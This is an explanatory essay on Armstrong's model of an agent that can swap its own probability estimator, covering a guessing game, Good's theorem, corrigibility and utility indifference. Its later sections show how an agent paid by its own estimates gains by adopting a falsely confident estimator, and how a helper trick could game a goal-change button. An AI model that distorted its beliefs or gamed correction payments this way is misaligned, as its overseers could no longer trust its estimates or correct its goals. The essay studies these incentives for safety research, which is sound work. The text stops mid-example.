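# Why an agent might replace its own probability estimator to gain reward

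## An agent that can choose how it estimates probabilities

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, usually to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designers write a rule that assigns a reward, which is a number, to everything the agent might observe. An agent rarely knows in advance what an action will lead to, so it needs a part that assigns probabilities to what might happen next, called its *probability estimator*.

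Most theory assumes that an agent's probability estimator is fixed. But a capable enough agent might be able to rewrite it, for example by installing better forecasting software on its own hardware. Choosing an estimator then becomes another action that the agent evaluates by its expected reward. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out two small cases using the same formal setup. In the first, a guessing game, the agent replaces its estimator with a better one. In the second, the designers compensate the agent for a change to its goal, and the agent collects more compensation by keeping its estimator than by switching, regardless of which one predicts better.

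### The loop and the value function

The agent and its environment take turns. On each turn the agent sends out an action *a* and the environment sends back an observation *o*. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history *h*. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: it takes a history and returns a probability for each available action. A reward function *r* turns each observation into a number between 0 and 1. (Some formulations differ slightly. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, have the environment deliver the reward as a separate signal alongside the observation. Armstrong computes it from the observation, which makes a change of goal easy to describe: swap *r* for another function and leave the rest alone.)

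Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent multiplies a reward *k* turns away by γ to the power *k*, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten turns from now adds about 0.35 to today's total. Discounting also keeps the total finite. Even a reward of 1 on every turn forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The value function V is the expected sum of these discounted future rewards. It has a convenient recursive form:

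V(π, h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₒ μ(o | h, a) [ r(o) + γ V(π, hao) ]

Here μ is the *true environment*, the process that produces the observations, and hao is the old history extended by the newest action and observation. Each action the policy might take, together with each observation that might follow, contributes the immediate reward plus γ times the value of hao. V is the average of these sums, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal policy is the one with the highest V.

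Take a warehouse robot with γ = 0.9 that must decide whether to use a short aisle. Getting through earns 1, and finding the aisle blocked earns 0. The robot has no access to μ, so it uses an estimator's probabilities in its place. Suppose the estimator gives the aisle a 70% chance of being clear, and puts the value of the rest of the shift at 0.5 if the robot gets through and 0.2 if it doesn't. The short aisle is then worth

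0.7 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) + 0.3 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.069.

If the long way round is worth 0.9, the robot takes the short aisle. If a second estimator gives a 40% chance of a clear aisle and the other figures stay fixed, the same sum comes to 0.688, and the robot goes the long way round. The history, the goal and the aisle are the same in both cases, so the robot acts differently only because its estimator is different.

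### AIXI and its uncomputable predictor

This kind of theory usually starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI doesn't know μ either, so it predicts with a *universal mixture*, ξ, a weighted average over a huge class of candidate environments. Each candidate starts with a weight, typically larger for simpler candidates, and each new observation shifts the weights towards the candidates that gave it a high probability. Suppose there were only two candidates, each with weight 0.5, and the first gave a probability of 0.9 to what then happened while the second gave 0.3. The mixture's probability was therefore 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies the first weight by 0.9/0.6 and the second by 0.3/0.6, which changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

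AIXI then searches exhaustively for the policy that does best under ξ. If the true environment μ is among the candidates, the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ, with probability 1, along the histories that the agent's policy generates. The proof that Catt and colleagues give relies on the fact that ξ always assigns a history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ assigns it. This fraction is the starting weight of μ. The predictions of ξ therefore cannot keep being much worse than those of μ.

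No machine can compute the mixture ξ exactly, because it sums over every computable environment, and no general procedure can separate the programs that will eventually output a next observation from those that will run forever. Catt and colleagues point to Context Tree Weighting, an algorithm that makes the mixture tractable for a smaller class of environments, those whose next observation depends on a limited stretch of recent history. But the smaller the class, the stronger the assumption that the true environment belongs to it. Any agent that someone could build will therefore use an estimator ρ that falls short of ξ, and an agent can choose between estimators because some are closer to ξ than others.

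AIXI also has no way to make this choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to describing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they sit outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. The survey gives the example of Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head. He may spend effort on finding out which game he is in, but never on changing how he thinks. A second character, Emmy, lives inside her environment and is smaller than it. She can improve herself, so she has to worry about whether an intended improvement will really help or will damage her original goals. Armstrong's model falls between the two. It keeps AIXI's turn-taking but gives the agent only one of Emmy's abilities, which is to change how it estimates probabilities.

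### Putting the estimator into the recursion

The addition is a function *g*. It takes the agent's action and its current estimator, and returns the estimator that the agent will use next turn. Most actions leave ρ alone, so that g(a, ρ) = ρ. A few replace it. The value function now needs to know which estimator is in use:

V(π, h, ρ) = Eρ( Σₐ π(a | h) Σₒ μ(o | h, a) [ r(o) + γ V(π, hao, g(a, ρ)) ] )

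The true environment μ now appears inside Eρ, the expectation under the current estimator, because the agent knows μ only through its estimates. The new estimator, g(a, ρ), computes the value on the right-hand side. The agent therefore judges a switch by using its current estimator to predict what the new one will compute.

This nested formula can give a high score to a switch that doesn't increase real reward. Suppose an estimator assigns certainty to a reward of 1 on every turn, whatever the agent does. Its value estimate is always the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). If the current estimator correctly forecasts that estimate, the formula gives the switch a near-perfect score, even though a robot using the new estimator has no reason to avoid a blocked aisle. The formula therefore tracks real reward only where the current estimator also predicts that the new one's estimates will be accurate. Armstrong's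 guessing game has that condition built in, but an arbitrary pair of estimators may not meet it.

Armstrong requires an estimator to handle three kinds of quantity. The first is the behaviour of μ, such as the chance that the aisle is clear. The second is the agent's own policy. Even though the agent has its policy, it must forecast its later actions because they depend on calculations it hasn't yet done. Catt and colleagues' agent, Self-AIXI, similarly keeps a second mixture, over policies, and treats its own actions as data to predict, but it never changes its rule for prediction. Their proof that its performance converges to AIXI's requires a condition on the policy that they conjecture, but do not prove, holds outside exotic cases.

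The last requirement is that an estimator must estimate the expectations of other estimators, which is demanding and has no counterpart in AIXI. Armstrong (2016), in *Double Corrigibility*, states this loosely, as a requirement that an estimator give sensible answers about itself and about any estimator that might replace it. He presented the whole construction as a sketch and wanted others to check the arguments. He left a full account of estimators that estimate one another to a future theory of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

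### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A robot that finds the short aisle blocked six mornings in a row will lower its 70% estimate that the aisle is clear. It has learned from a longer history, but it still uses the same rule to turn histories into probabilities. The mixture ξ changes only in this way, with a fixed rule updating its weights.

Changing the estimator means changing that rule, so the current and new estimators can return different probabilities for the same history. Both can be reasonable when computation is limited. Suppose the robot has the full delivery schedule on file, and the schedule determines which aisles will be blocked, but the robot doesn't have time to work through it. Its 70% then reflects logical uncertainty, because the robot has the evidence it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from it. A faster estimator could replace the 70% with something close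 to 0 or 1 without any new observations. Alexei has no logical uncertainty, because he knows every consequence of the rules of every game he might be playing.

A change of goal replaces the reward function, *r*, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the manager might tell the robot to save battery from now on, so that a clear aisle no longer earns reward. Armstrong models this with another function, *f*, which takes the current reward function and the latest observation and returns the next reward function. The goal therefore changes in response to what the agent observes, whereas *g* changes the estimator in response to what the agent does. But an agent that can influence its observations may also be able to influence its goal.

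The robot could also tamper with its observations, for example by taping a photograph of an empty aisle over its camera. Since *r* depends only on what the camera shows, the robot would then collect a reward of 1 on every turn, and a perfectly accurate estimator would predict that. The reward function would be unchanged, but the camera would no longer show the aisle. Swapping the estimator does not affect the camera, and in the basic model it can raise the robot's reward only by changing how the robot acts.

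A change to an agent's policy, goal or estimator counts as *self-modification* when the agent's own action causes it. Learning and sensor tampering do not count, although sensor tampering would worry the agent's owners just as much.

### Corrigibility, and a quarrel over the word

Designers may want to change an agent's goal because they got *r* wrong the first time. An agent that maximises *r* has a reason to stop them, because an agent with a different goal will usually earn less *r*. *Corrigibility* is the property of not resisting or manipulating authorised correction, including shutdown or a change of goal. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. The 2026 version of the paper instead describes goals that allow changes "requested through designated channels", which makes it clearer that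 not everyone is authorised to change the agent. *Embedded Agency* uses a slightly more demanding definition, which includes actively helping with one's own modification.

An early approach to the problem appears in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets out what the method has to achieve for an AI with a switch that changes it from one goal to another. The AI should want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself, but it should not want to cause or prevent the pressing of the switch. In Armstrong's version, the agent receives extra utility at the moment of change to make up for whatever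 it stands to lose.

Robert Miles suggested the word "corrigible" in 2014, and a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced it to the technical literature. In his 2016 posts, Armstrong used "corrigibility" to mean only utility indifference, which explains the title of *Double Corrigibility*. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who said they had helped bring the word into the field, objected that corrigibility was the name of a broad and still vague problem, and that utility indifference was one attempt to solve it. The commenter compared Armstrong's usage to using "managing uncertainty" to mean fuzzy logic. Armstrong accepted the correction, though he reserved the right to call particular agents corrigible.

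One reader of *Double Corrigibility* objected that indifference to correction is not enough, and that an AI should actively seek correction as evidence about a goal it knows only imperfectly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that this was the better plan but acknowledged that no concrete proposal for it quite worked. He ranked Armstrong's approach of modifying the utility function "at best plan C". Armstrong replied that the better people understand the problem, the less of this modification they will need. On either view, an agent can be perfectly indifferent to a change of goal and still fall short of corrigibility. Its indifference also doesn't determine what it will do to its own probability estimator before anyone changes the goal.

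Expected reward should mostly favour the same changes of estimator that the designers would want, as long as the estimator affects reward only through the agent's actions, *r* captures what the designers want, and the current estimator judges the new one correctly. This agreement may not hold once some of the reward depends on the estimates themselves, as the payments for a change of goal do.

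## The case for switching: a better predictor earns more reward

As long as an agent earns reward only through its actions, it has a reason to want a better probability estimator, because better predictions lead to better actions. Armstrong's guessing game is close to the simplest possible example.

### The guessing game

The game lasts two turns. On turn 1 the agent can keep its current estimator, ρ₁, or replace it with ρ₂. On turn 2 it guesses heads or tails, and earns a reward of 1 if the guess matches the environment's output and 0 if it doesn't. There is no other reward. The environment is deterministic but so complex that ρ₁ gives each side a probability of 0.5, whereas ρ₂ predicts the outcome perfectly.

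Suppose the agent keeps ρ₁. Heads and tails then look equally good on turn 2, so it might as well pick at random. It has a 0.25 chance of guessing heads and being right, and a 0.25 chance of guessing tails and being right. The two kinds of mismatch earn nothing, so the game is worth

0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5.

Guessing heads every time would also earn 0.5, because ρ₁ assigns heads a probability of 0.5. No guessing strategy earns more under ρ₁'s probabilities.

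If the agent switches, it will guess whichever side ρ₂ predicts and will always be right. On turn 1, ρ₁ still can't tell which side that will be. It therefore gives a probability of 0.5 to a correct guess of heads, 0.5 to a correct guess of tails, and 0 to both kinds of mismatch:

0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.

These are the values on turn 2. On turn 1 the agent multiplies both by γ, so with γ = 0.9 it compares 0.45 with 0.9. Switching is worth twice as much at any discount rate, so the optimal policy switches on turn 1.

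Armstrong says that ρ₁ "knows" that ρ₂ is perfect, meaning formally that the absolute difference between ρ₂'s estimates and the truth has an expected value of zero under ρ₁. Without the absolute value, a useless estimator that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 would also pass this test. Its estimate is 0.5 too low when heads comes up and 0.5 too high when tails comes up, and these errors average to zero because ρ₁ assigns the two outcomes equal probability. Absolute differences can't cancel, so their average is zero only if ρ₁ assigns zero probability to any error.

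### When switching has a price

Armstrong's switch is free and his predictor never fails. To see how much depends on this, suppose that ρ₂ is right with probability *q*, whichever side comes up, and that the agent must give up a reward of *c* on turn 1 to install it. (These additions to the game, and the numbers below, are only illustrations.) Switching is now worth γq, and keeping ρ₁ is worth c + 0.5γ. The agent switches if

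γ(q − 0.5) > c,

so it breaks even at q = 0.5 + c/γ. With γ = 0.9 and a price of 0.18, ρ₂ has to be right 70% of the time. Even a perfect predictor isn't worth more than 0.45.

A single guess gives the agent little chance to make up for what it loses by switching. If the game repeats every turn from turn 2 onwards and ρ₁ never gets better at it, the agent gains an advantage of q − 0.5 each turn. The discounted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 times that advantage, so the break-even value of q falls from 70% to 52%.

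Omohundro (2008) argued earlier, in *The basic AI drives*, that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that systems would improve themselves because more efficient algorithms or faster learning would permanently raise their performance. But a change that subtly alters a system's goals could also do lasting damage, so he expects a system to study itself in detail before it changes anything.

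Omohundro also doubted that forbidding self-improvement would work. A system that can't edit its own code might build another agent to do the improved computations, or add a new layer of software and make its changes there. In the guessing game, a ban on replacing ρ₁ would achieve little if the agent could run ρ₂ on another machine and copy its guesses. Armstrong didn't want to remove the incentive entirely. In his May 2016 post *Double indifference is better indifference*, he considered compensating an agent for the whole effect of a change of estimator, so that it would gain nothing from the change. He rejected this because the new estimator might be much more accurate, and he wanted the agent to keep that benefit.

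Omohundro's argument is informal, and much of it depends on whether the system can tell an improvement from damage. In the guessing game, Armstrong assumes that ρ₁ can.

### Trusting a prediction without knowing it

The game requires ρ₁ to be certain that ρ₂ is right while having no idea which side ρ₂ will name. A person can similarly be sure that a calculator will give the correct middle digit of a long product without knowing the digit. The uncertainty of ρ₁ could be purely logical in the same way, since nothing in Armstrong's environment is random.

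If the agent could also tell from ρ₁ that ρ₂ would predict heads, it could infer from both facts that heads will come up. It would then guess heads and earn 1 without switching, so switching would add no reward.

Suppose ρ₁ gives a probability of 0.8 that ρ₂ will name heads. Because ρ₂ is always right, ρ₁ must also give heads a probability of 0.8. The agent can expect a reward of 0.8 by guessing heads, so switching adds only 0.2. With a perfect predictor, the gain from switching equals the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong. This chance is largest when ρ₁ gives each side 0.5, which is the case Armstrong chose.

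### Good's theorem

The value of a good predictor follows from a general result about information. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. In his example, someone betting on a horse named Eclipse might know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or might know many other relevant facts as well. The view of probability that Ayer was criticising holds that each body of evidence fixes its own probability of a win, and that both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence. This leaves it unclear why the bettor should use the better-informed one.

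In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing than by choosing straight away (recounted in Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Before him, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage had included a proof in a 1954 book.

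The proof is short. Let *j* stand for one of the available acts and *k* for one of the possible results of the observation. Write f(j, k) for the probability of result *k* multiplied by the expected reward of act *j* given that result. An agent that chooses straight away has to pick a single act to cover every result, so it expects

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each result, so it expects

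Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

For each possible result of the observation, the f of the act the uninformed agent picks is at most the largest f available for that result. The same holds for the sums over all results, so the informed agent expects at least as much reward as the uninformed agent. The two sums are equal only if a single act is best, or tied for best, for every result.

In Armstrong's game, the observation is the side that ρ₂ names. The values of f are as follows:

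| | ρ₂ names heads | ρ₂ names tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guess tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best guess for each result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The uninformed agent has to choose one of the first two rows. The informed agent gets the bottom row, which has the same total as switching.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same inequality for an agent that acts over many turns. Here the information is part of the agent's own history, and the agent never expects less reward from choosing its next action with more of that history in view. According to Torsell, Good had similarly treated looking something up in one's own records as an observation like any other, so the theorem also supports using evidence one already has.

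An agent also has a reason to protect its observations when accurate ones help it earn more reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a guessing task similar to Armstrong's, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 when its action matches a hidden variable. If the agent's model gives each value of the variable a probability of 0.5, its expected reward is 0.5 whatever it does. But the hidden variable always equals the value a visible variable had one turn earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can do much better. The agent can also overwrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* argues that it won't, because its reward depends on the hidden variable and fake observations would only make that variable harder to guess. The warehouse robot with a photograph over its camera has no such reason to avoid faking its observations, since its reward depends only on what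 the camera shows.

### Where free information does harm

According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Good's theorem requires that the agent's acts don't influence which state the world is in, that its preferences stay consistent over time, and that its probabilities are mathematically well behaved. The first requirement often fails in games against other players, where extra information can lower an agent's expected reward.

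Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes some simple cases in which free information leaves a person worse off. In one, a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography can find out who the villain is before choosing between them. Finding out spoils the novel, so the reader chooses the biography and enjoys it less than they would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel.

Another of his cases looks much more like the guessing game. A psychologist puts $1 into whichever of two boxes she thinks a person will take, and nothing into the other. Someone else has seen where the money went and offers the person a note naming the box. The person thinks the note is 90% likely to be right. The person can expect $1 by ignoring the note, but only $0.90 by reading it and taking the box it names. (Schwarz assumes the person judges an act by what it would cause.) A 90% reliable predictor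 would be very useful in Armstrong's game, but here it lowers the expected payout, because the psychologist has already put the money in the box she thinks the person would take without the note.

Neither problem arises in Armstrong's game. The side that comes up doesn't depend on how the agent guesses or which estimator it uses, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1 no matter how the agent reached it.

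### Consulting a predictor and adopting it

The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly on the result and then choose the best act, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. He imagines two agents who can't count on gaining from free information: a prisoner who expects his captor to put a "mindworm" into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then deliberately picks the worst act.

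An agent can meet this requirement by *consulting* ρ₂. It keeps ρ₁, treats ρ₂'s prediction as one more observation, and uses ρ₁ to work out what the prediction implies. If it *adopts* ρ₂ instead, it no longer has ρ₁ to interpret the prediction, so it guesses whichever side ρ₂ favours, even where ρ₁ would have led it to guess the other. Good's theorem on its own therefore covers consulting a predictor but not adopting it.

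The difference between consulting a predictor and adopting it is largest when the predictor is usually wrong. Suppose ρ₂ is right with probability 0.2 and ρ₁ reflects this. If the agent consults ρ₂ and it predicts heads, ρ₁ assigns tails a probability of 0.8. The agent guesses the opposite of every prediction and earns 0.8 on average. If it adopts ρ₂, it follows the predictions and earns 0.2, less than the 0.5 it earned without help. The adopting agent is in much the same position as the prisoner with the mindworm.

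| Chance that ρ₂ is right | Keep ρ₁ and ignore ρ₂ | Consult ρ₂ | Adopt ρ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Adopting ρ₂ can also lower expected reward when ρ₂ does better than chance. Suppose ρ₁ gives heads a probability of 0.9, while ρ₂ uses other evidence and is right with probability 0.7, whichever side comes up. An agent that adopts ρ₂ expects a reward of 0.7, but would expect 0.9 from guessing heads. If the agent instead keeps ρ₁ and treats ρ₂'s prediction as evidence, it loses nothing. When ρ₂ predicts tails, the agent compares 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for heads with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for tails, and still guesses heads. It therefore guesses heads whatever ρ₂ predicts, and still expects 0.9.

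If consulting ρ₂ took no extra computation, it could never be worse than adopting ρ₂, judged by ρ₁'s probabilities, because a consulting agent can always copy ρ₂'s guess. An agent therefore needs another reason to adopt ρ₂, and the obvious one is that consulting does take extra computation, since the agent must run both estimators and work out what each new prediction implies. An agent could also get the full benefit of consulting by switching to a combined estimator, if one were available, that runs ρ₂ and then corrects the result as ρ₁ would have done.

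Skyrms gives a condition under which the guarantee extends to almost any change of belief, including a switch of estimator. Given that the agent will later assign heads a probability of 0.7, its present probability of heads should also be 0.7, and the same should hold for any other probabilities it might end up with. The proof doesn't depend on what causes the change, so it covers an agent that makes no new observation and simply thinks harder, which may be all that ρ₂ does in a deterministic environment. The predictor that is right only 20% of the time fails the condition, because ρ₁ gives heads a probability of only 0.2 given that the predictor is sure of heads. It is hard to show that a real predictor meets the condition.

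### What mistaken beliefs cost

So far, ρ₁'s estimate of ρ₂'s reliability has been accurate. If ρ₁ assigned ρ₂ an 80% chance of being right when the true chance was 20%, the agent would adopt ρ₂ and earn an average reward of 0.2.

Smaller errors seem to be less of a problem. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that can change themselves in any way. Some had slightly inaccurate beliefs about the environment but always chose the best option according to those beliefs. In the worst case, they lost no more than similar agents that couldn't modify themselves, and the loss didn't grow over time. This is because they never made a change that looked harmful given their nearly correct beliefs.

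If ε is the largest error in the agent's beliefs, the bound on its loss is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1.65, out of a maximum possible value of 10.

Agents that choose badly can lose more. If an agent has accurate beliefs but may pick options that fall short of the best by up to ε, the bound on its loss grows by a factor of 1/γ every turn. With the same numbers, the bound starts at 0.01 and reaches the full 10 by turn 67. The loss can build up because one slightly bad choice may produce a successor that makes worse ones. Tětek and colleagues note that this is the worst case and not every such agent would do this badly, but they still find the prospect worrying in the long term.

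This supports the case for switching, at least for agents that choose well. But in the model, self-modification brings no reward of its own and has no direct effect on the environment, so the result doesn't apply to an agent whose designers give it rewards that depend on its estimator.

### Accuracy that earns nothing

In the guessing game, the agent's reward depends only on which side its estimator gives the higher probability, not on how high that probability is. The agent can therefore earn less reward with a more accurate estimator.

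For example, one estimator might always give a probability of 0.51 to the side that comes up, while another gives 0.99 to that side nine times in ten and 0.99 to the wrong side otherwise. An agent using the first estimator always guesses correctly and earns 1, while an agent using the second earns 0.9 on average.

A common measure of accuracy is squared error, which here is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability given to the side that came up. Lower is better. The cautious estimator has an error of 0.49² = 0.2401 every time. The bold one has an average error of

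0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² = 0.0981.

The bold estimator is therefore much more accurate by this measure, but an agent that maximises reward would choose the cautious one. (An agent that knew how the cautious estimator worked could also consult it and treat every 0.51 as certainty. It would still earn 1, and its squared error would fall to zero.)

The ranking reverses in another game. Suppose the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns 1 minus the squared distance between its number and the outcome, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. It does best by naming its own probability of heads. It would earn 0.7599 with the cautious estimator and 0.9019 with the bold one, so it would switch from cautious to bold. Designers who want to read an agent's probabilities, not just get good guesses from it, should therefore check whether its task rewards accurate probabilities.

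*Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives a general account of this. For any decision problem, G(p) is the reward an agent expects if it holds the belief *p* and acts optimally on it. This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every such convex function also corresponds to some decision problem. In the guessing game, G(p) is the larger of *p* and 1 − p, and its graph is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. In the number-naming game, G(p) is 1 − p(1 − p), and its graph is a smooth bowl.

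Good's theorem also follows from the convexity of G. An agent's belief before an observation equals the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards. Because G is convex, its average over those later beliefs is at least as high as G at the earlier belief, and the difference is the value of the observation.

Suppose an observation will move the agent's probability of heads from 0.8 to either 0.7 or 0.9, with equal chances. In the guessing game it has no value, because the agent will guess heads in either case and expects a reward of 0.8 with or without it. In the number-naming game it raises the expected reward from 0.84 to 0.85, so the agent would give up as much as 0.01 of reward to get it.

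## The danger: an agent paid by its own estimates can gain by distorting them

In the games so far, an estimator affects reward only by changing what the agent guesses. Utility indifference adds a reward term that the agent's own estimator calculates. An agent that can change its estimator can therefore change the size of that term.

### The price of a new goal

Armstrong's early post *Proper value learning through indifference* introduces the payment with the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation. Someone wants the donor to give to Oxfam instead, where the donor thinks a pound does a tenth as much good. The donor should agree if the other person gives £9 to the foundation, since the donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the foundation. The payment should equal the difference in value between the two options.

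Designers who want to change an agent's goal from *u* to *v* can pay it directly in utility. (Both goals are functions that score how things turn out, as a reward function does.) At the moment of change the agent receives the compensatory reward

C = E(u | u→u) − E(v | u→v).

E is the expectation under the agent's estimator, u→v means the change went through, and u→u means it failed. The agent receives an amount C, which is its estimate of *u* had the change failed, minus its estimate of *v* given the change. From then on it maximises v + C. C is now a constant, so it doesn't affect which actions serve *v* best.

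Suppose the warehouse robot is about to switch from making deliveries to saving battery. It expects to score 8 on deliveries if the change fails and 3 on saving battery if the change goes through, so C is 5. After the change it expects 3 + 5 = 8, the same as if the change had failed. If it expected 12 from saving battery, C would be −4 and the total would still be 8. The estimate of *v* always cancels:

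E(v | u→v) + C = E(u | u→u).

The robot therefore gains nothing by causing the change or by preventing it.

The donor judges both charities by the same values, but the second term of C has to use the new goal. Suppose *v* is u − 10. The agent would behave the same way under either goal and achieve the same *u*, so a payment based only on *u* would be zero. But its score would fall by 10, so the agent would resist the change. Subtracting the estimate of *v* instead gives C = 10, which makes up the loss.

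Armstrong's 2010 report used a single goal and a random event, such as a quantum measurement wired to a detonator. If the event sets off the explosives, the agent's utility is adjusted by the same kind of difference, subtracting the utility it expects given the explosion and adding the utility it would have expected from the same history without one. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the event don't depend on how likely the explosion is. He preferred a quantum measurement to anything predictable because an agent that had ruled out the no-explosion outcome would have to divide zero by zero to calculate that outcome's value. For the same reason, the later version gives every change of goal a tiny chance of failing, such as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

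This chance of failure also blocks a trick that a commenter raised under *Double indifference is better indifference*. An agent that values paperclips builds a helper, which will receive enough material for between 1 and 10 of them. The helper presses a button to change the agent's goal whenever it receives enough for only 5 or fewer. If u→u meant only that nobody pressed the button, the agent's estimate of *u* would come entirely from the cases where the helper receives enough for 6 or more, which average 8. The agent would then be rewarded as if every case were one of these, so it would expect 8 instead of 5.5, the average over all cases.

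Armstrong replied that u→u means someone pressed the button but the change failed. Under that definition, the unlucky cases are worth 3 on average, and the total is 5.5 with or without the trick. He wrote that the agent has no incentive to "gerrymander probability mass", but it does have an incentive to "gerrymander the probability estimator".

### Acting as though the change will fail

Even with a fixed and accurate estimator, a compensated agent behaves oddly. Suppose it can get 4 under *u* now, or 6 if it waits, but its goal will change before then. It waits, because waiting raises the first term of C from 4 to 6. When the chance to get 6 comes, the agent ignores it because it now has a different goal. Armstrong also noted that such an agent would bet at any odds that it will never acquire the new goal.

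The agent also doesn't prepare for the new goal. If the robot could raise its expected score on saving battery from 3 to 7 by charging up beforehand, C would fall from 5 to 1, and the robot would gain nothing. Arbital reports an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Because *v* has a minus sign in front of it, a larger payment offsets any damage the agent does to its future performance under *v*, so an agent that can modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

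### Why the agent has to set its own price

The designers might try to calculate C themselves. Suppose they think the robot would score only 6 on deliveries, so they set C to 3. The robot, which expects 8 from deliveries, now expects 3 + 3 = 6 from the change and has a reason to resist it. If they set C to 7, it would expect 10 and have a reason to bring the change about. The robot is indifferent only when C is 5, the difference between its own two estimates. Armstrong's 2017 post *indifference and compensatory rewards* gives a general formula that takes both terms from "the agent's own valuation".

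This is harmless as long as nobody can alter the estimator. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) excludes the problem by assuming that the agent knows and uses the true environment μ. But an agent that chooses its estimator also chooses the size of C. Armstrong's *Double Corrigibility* warned that an agent expecting a change of goal has an incentive to replace E with an estimator that gives a high value for *u* and a low one for *v*. Hudson calls this incentive a major issue for utility indifference.

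The 2010 report had briefly mentioned this danger. Its method requires sorting possible worlds by their shared history, which humans are unlikely to manage. Armstrong therefore considered leaving the sorting to the AI, but thought this could be dangerous because the AI would meanwhile be improving "both itself and its view of the world".

*Double Corrigibility* describes two limits on the incentive. The agent gains only if a change of goal is coming. It must also use the new estimator for its later decisions, so it won't ruin the estimator completely, though Armstrong thought the agent could "twist it a bit".

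Some agents need no extra reward. An *off-policy* learner estimates how well it could do by acting optimally, regardless of how it actually acts. If the designers interrupt such an agent without changing its goal, both terms of the formula are the same quantity. C is then zero whichever estimator computes it, so the agent gains nothing by distorting its estimates.

### A coin toss that rewards a false belief

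*Example of double indifference*, which Armstrong posted in May 2017, reduces the problem to a coin toss. The agent starts with a goal *u* that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Before the toss, the designers will replace it with *v*, which gives 1 for tails and 0 for heads. The agent can't influence the coin or stop the change. Before the change, it decides only whether to keep an estimator that gives heads a probability of 0.5 or adopt one that gives it a probability of 1.

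If the agent keeps its estimator, both goals have an expected value of 0.5 when the change comes, so C is 0. The agent then expects a total of 0.5.

If it adopts the other estimator, that estimator will compute C. It will put *u* at 1 and *v* at 0, so the agent will receive 1 − 0 = 1. The current estimator still makes the decision, though, and it gives tails a probability of 0.5. The agent therefore expects 0.5 from *v* as well, which brings the total to

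0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

The agent can see that the new estimator is unjustifiably certain, but adopts it because the false certainty raises its reward. The direction of the error matters, because an estimator certain of tails would make C equal to −1 and the total −0.5.

The same sum works for any pair of estimators. Let *h* be the current estimator's probability of heads and *p* the new one's. C is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the agent expects 1 − h from *v*, so its total is 2p − h. If it keeps its estimator, p equals h and the total is h. Switching therefore gains it

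2(p − h).

Each 0.01 of unjustified confidence in heads is worth 0.02.

A better predictor brings no such gain. Suppose the current estimator gives each side of the coin a probability of 0.5, and the new one will predict the flip correctly. C will be 1 if the new estimator predicts heads and −1 if it predicts tails, so C averages zero. The agent gains from distortion in this example because it can predict which way the new estimator will err.

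### When bad decisions cost more than the payment

So far the agent has nothing to decide after the switch, so a bad estimator does it no harm. To test whether the incentive survives when accuracy matters, Armstrong adds a side bet on tails, which the agent can accept or decline after its goal has changed. Suppose the bet costs 0.25 and pays 1 on tails, and that its winnings count equally under both goals. (These stakes are illustrative.)

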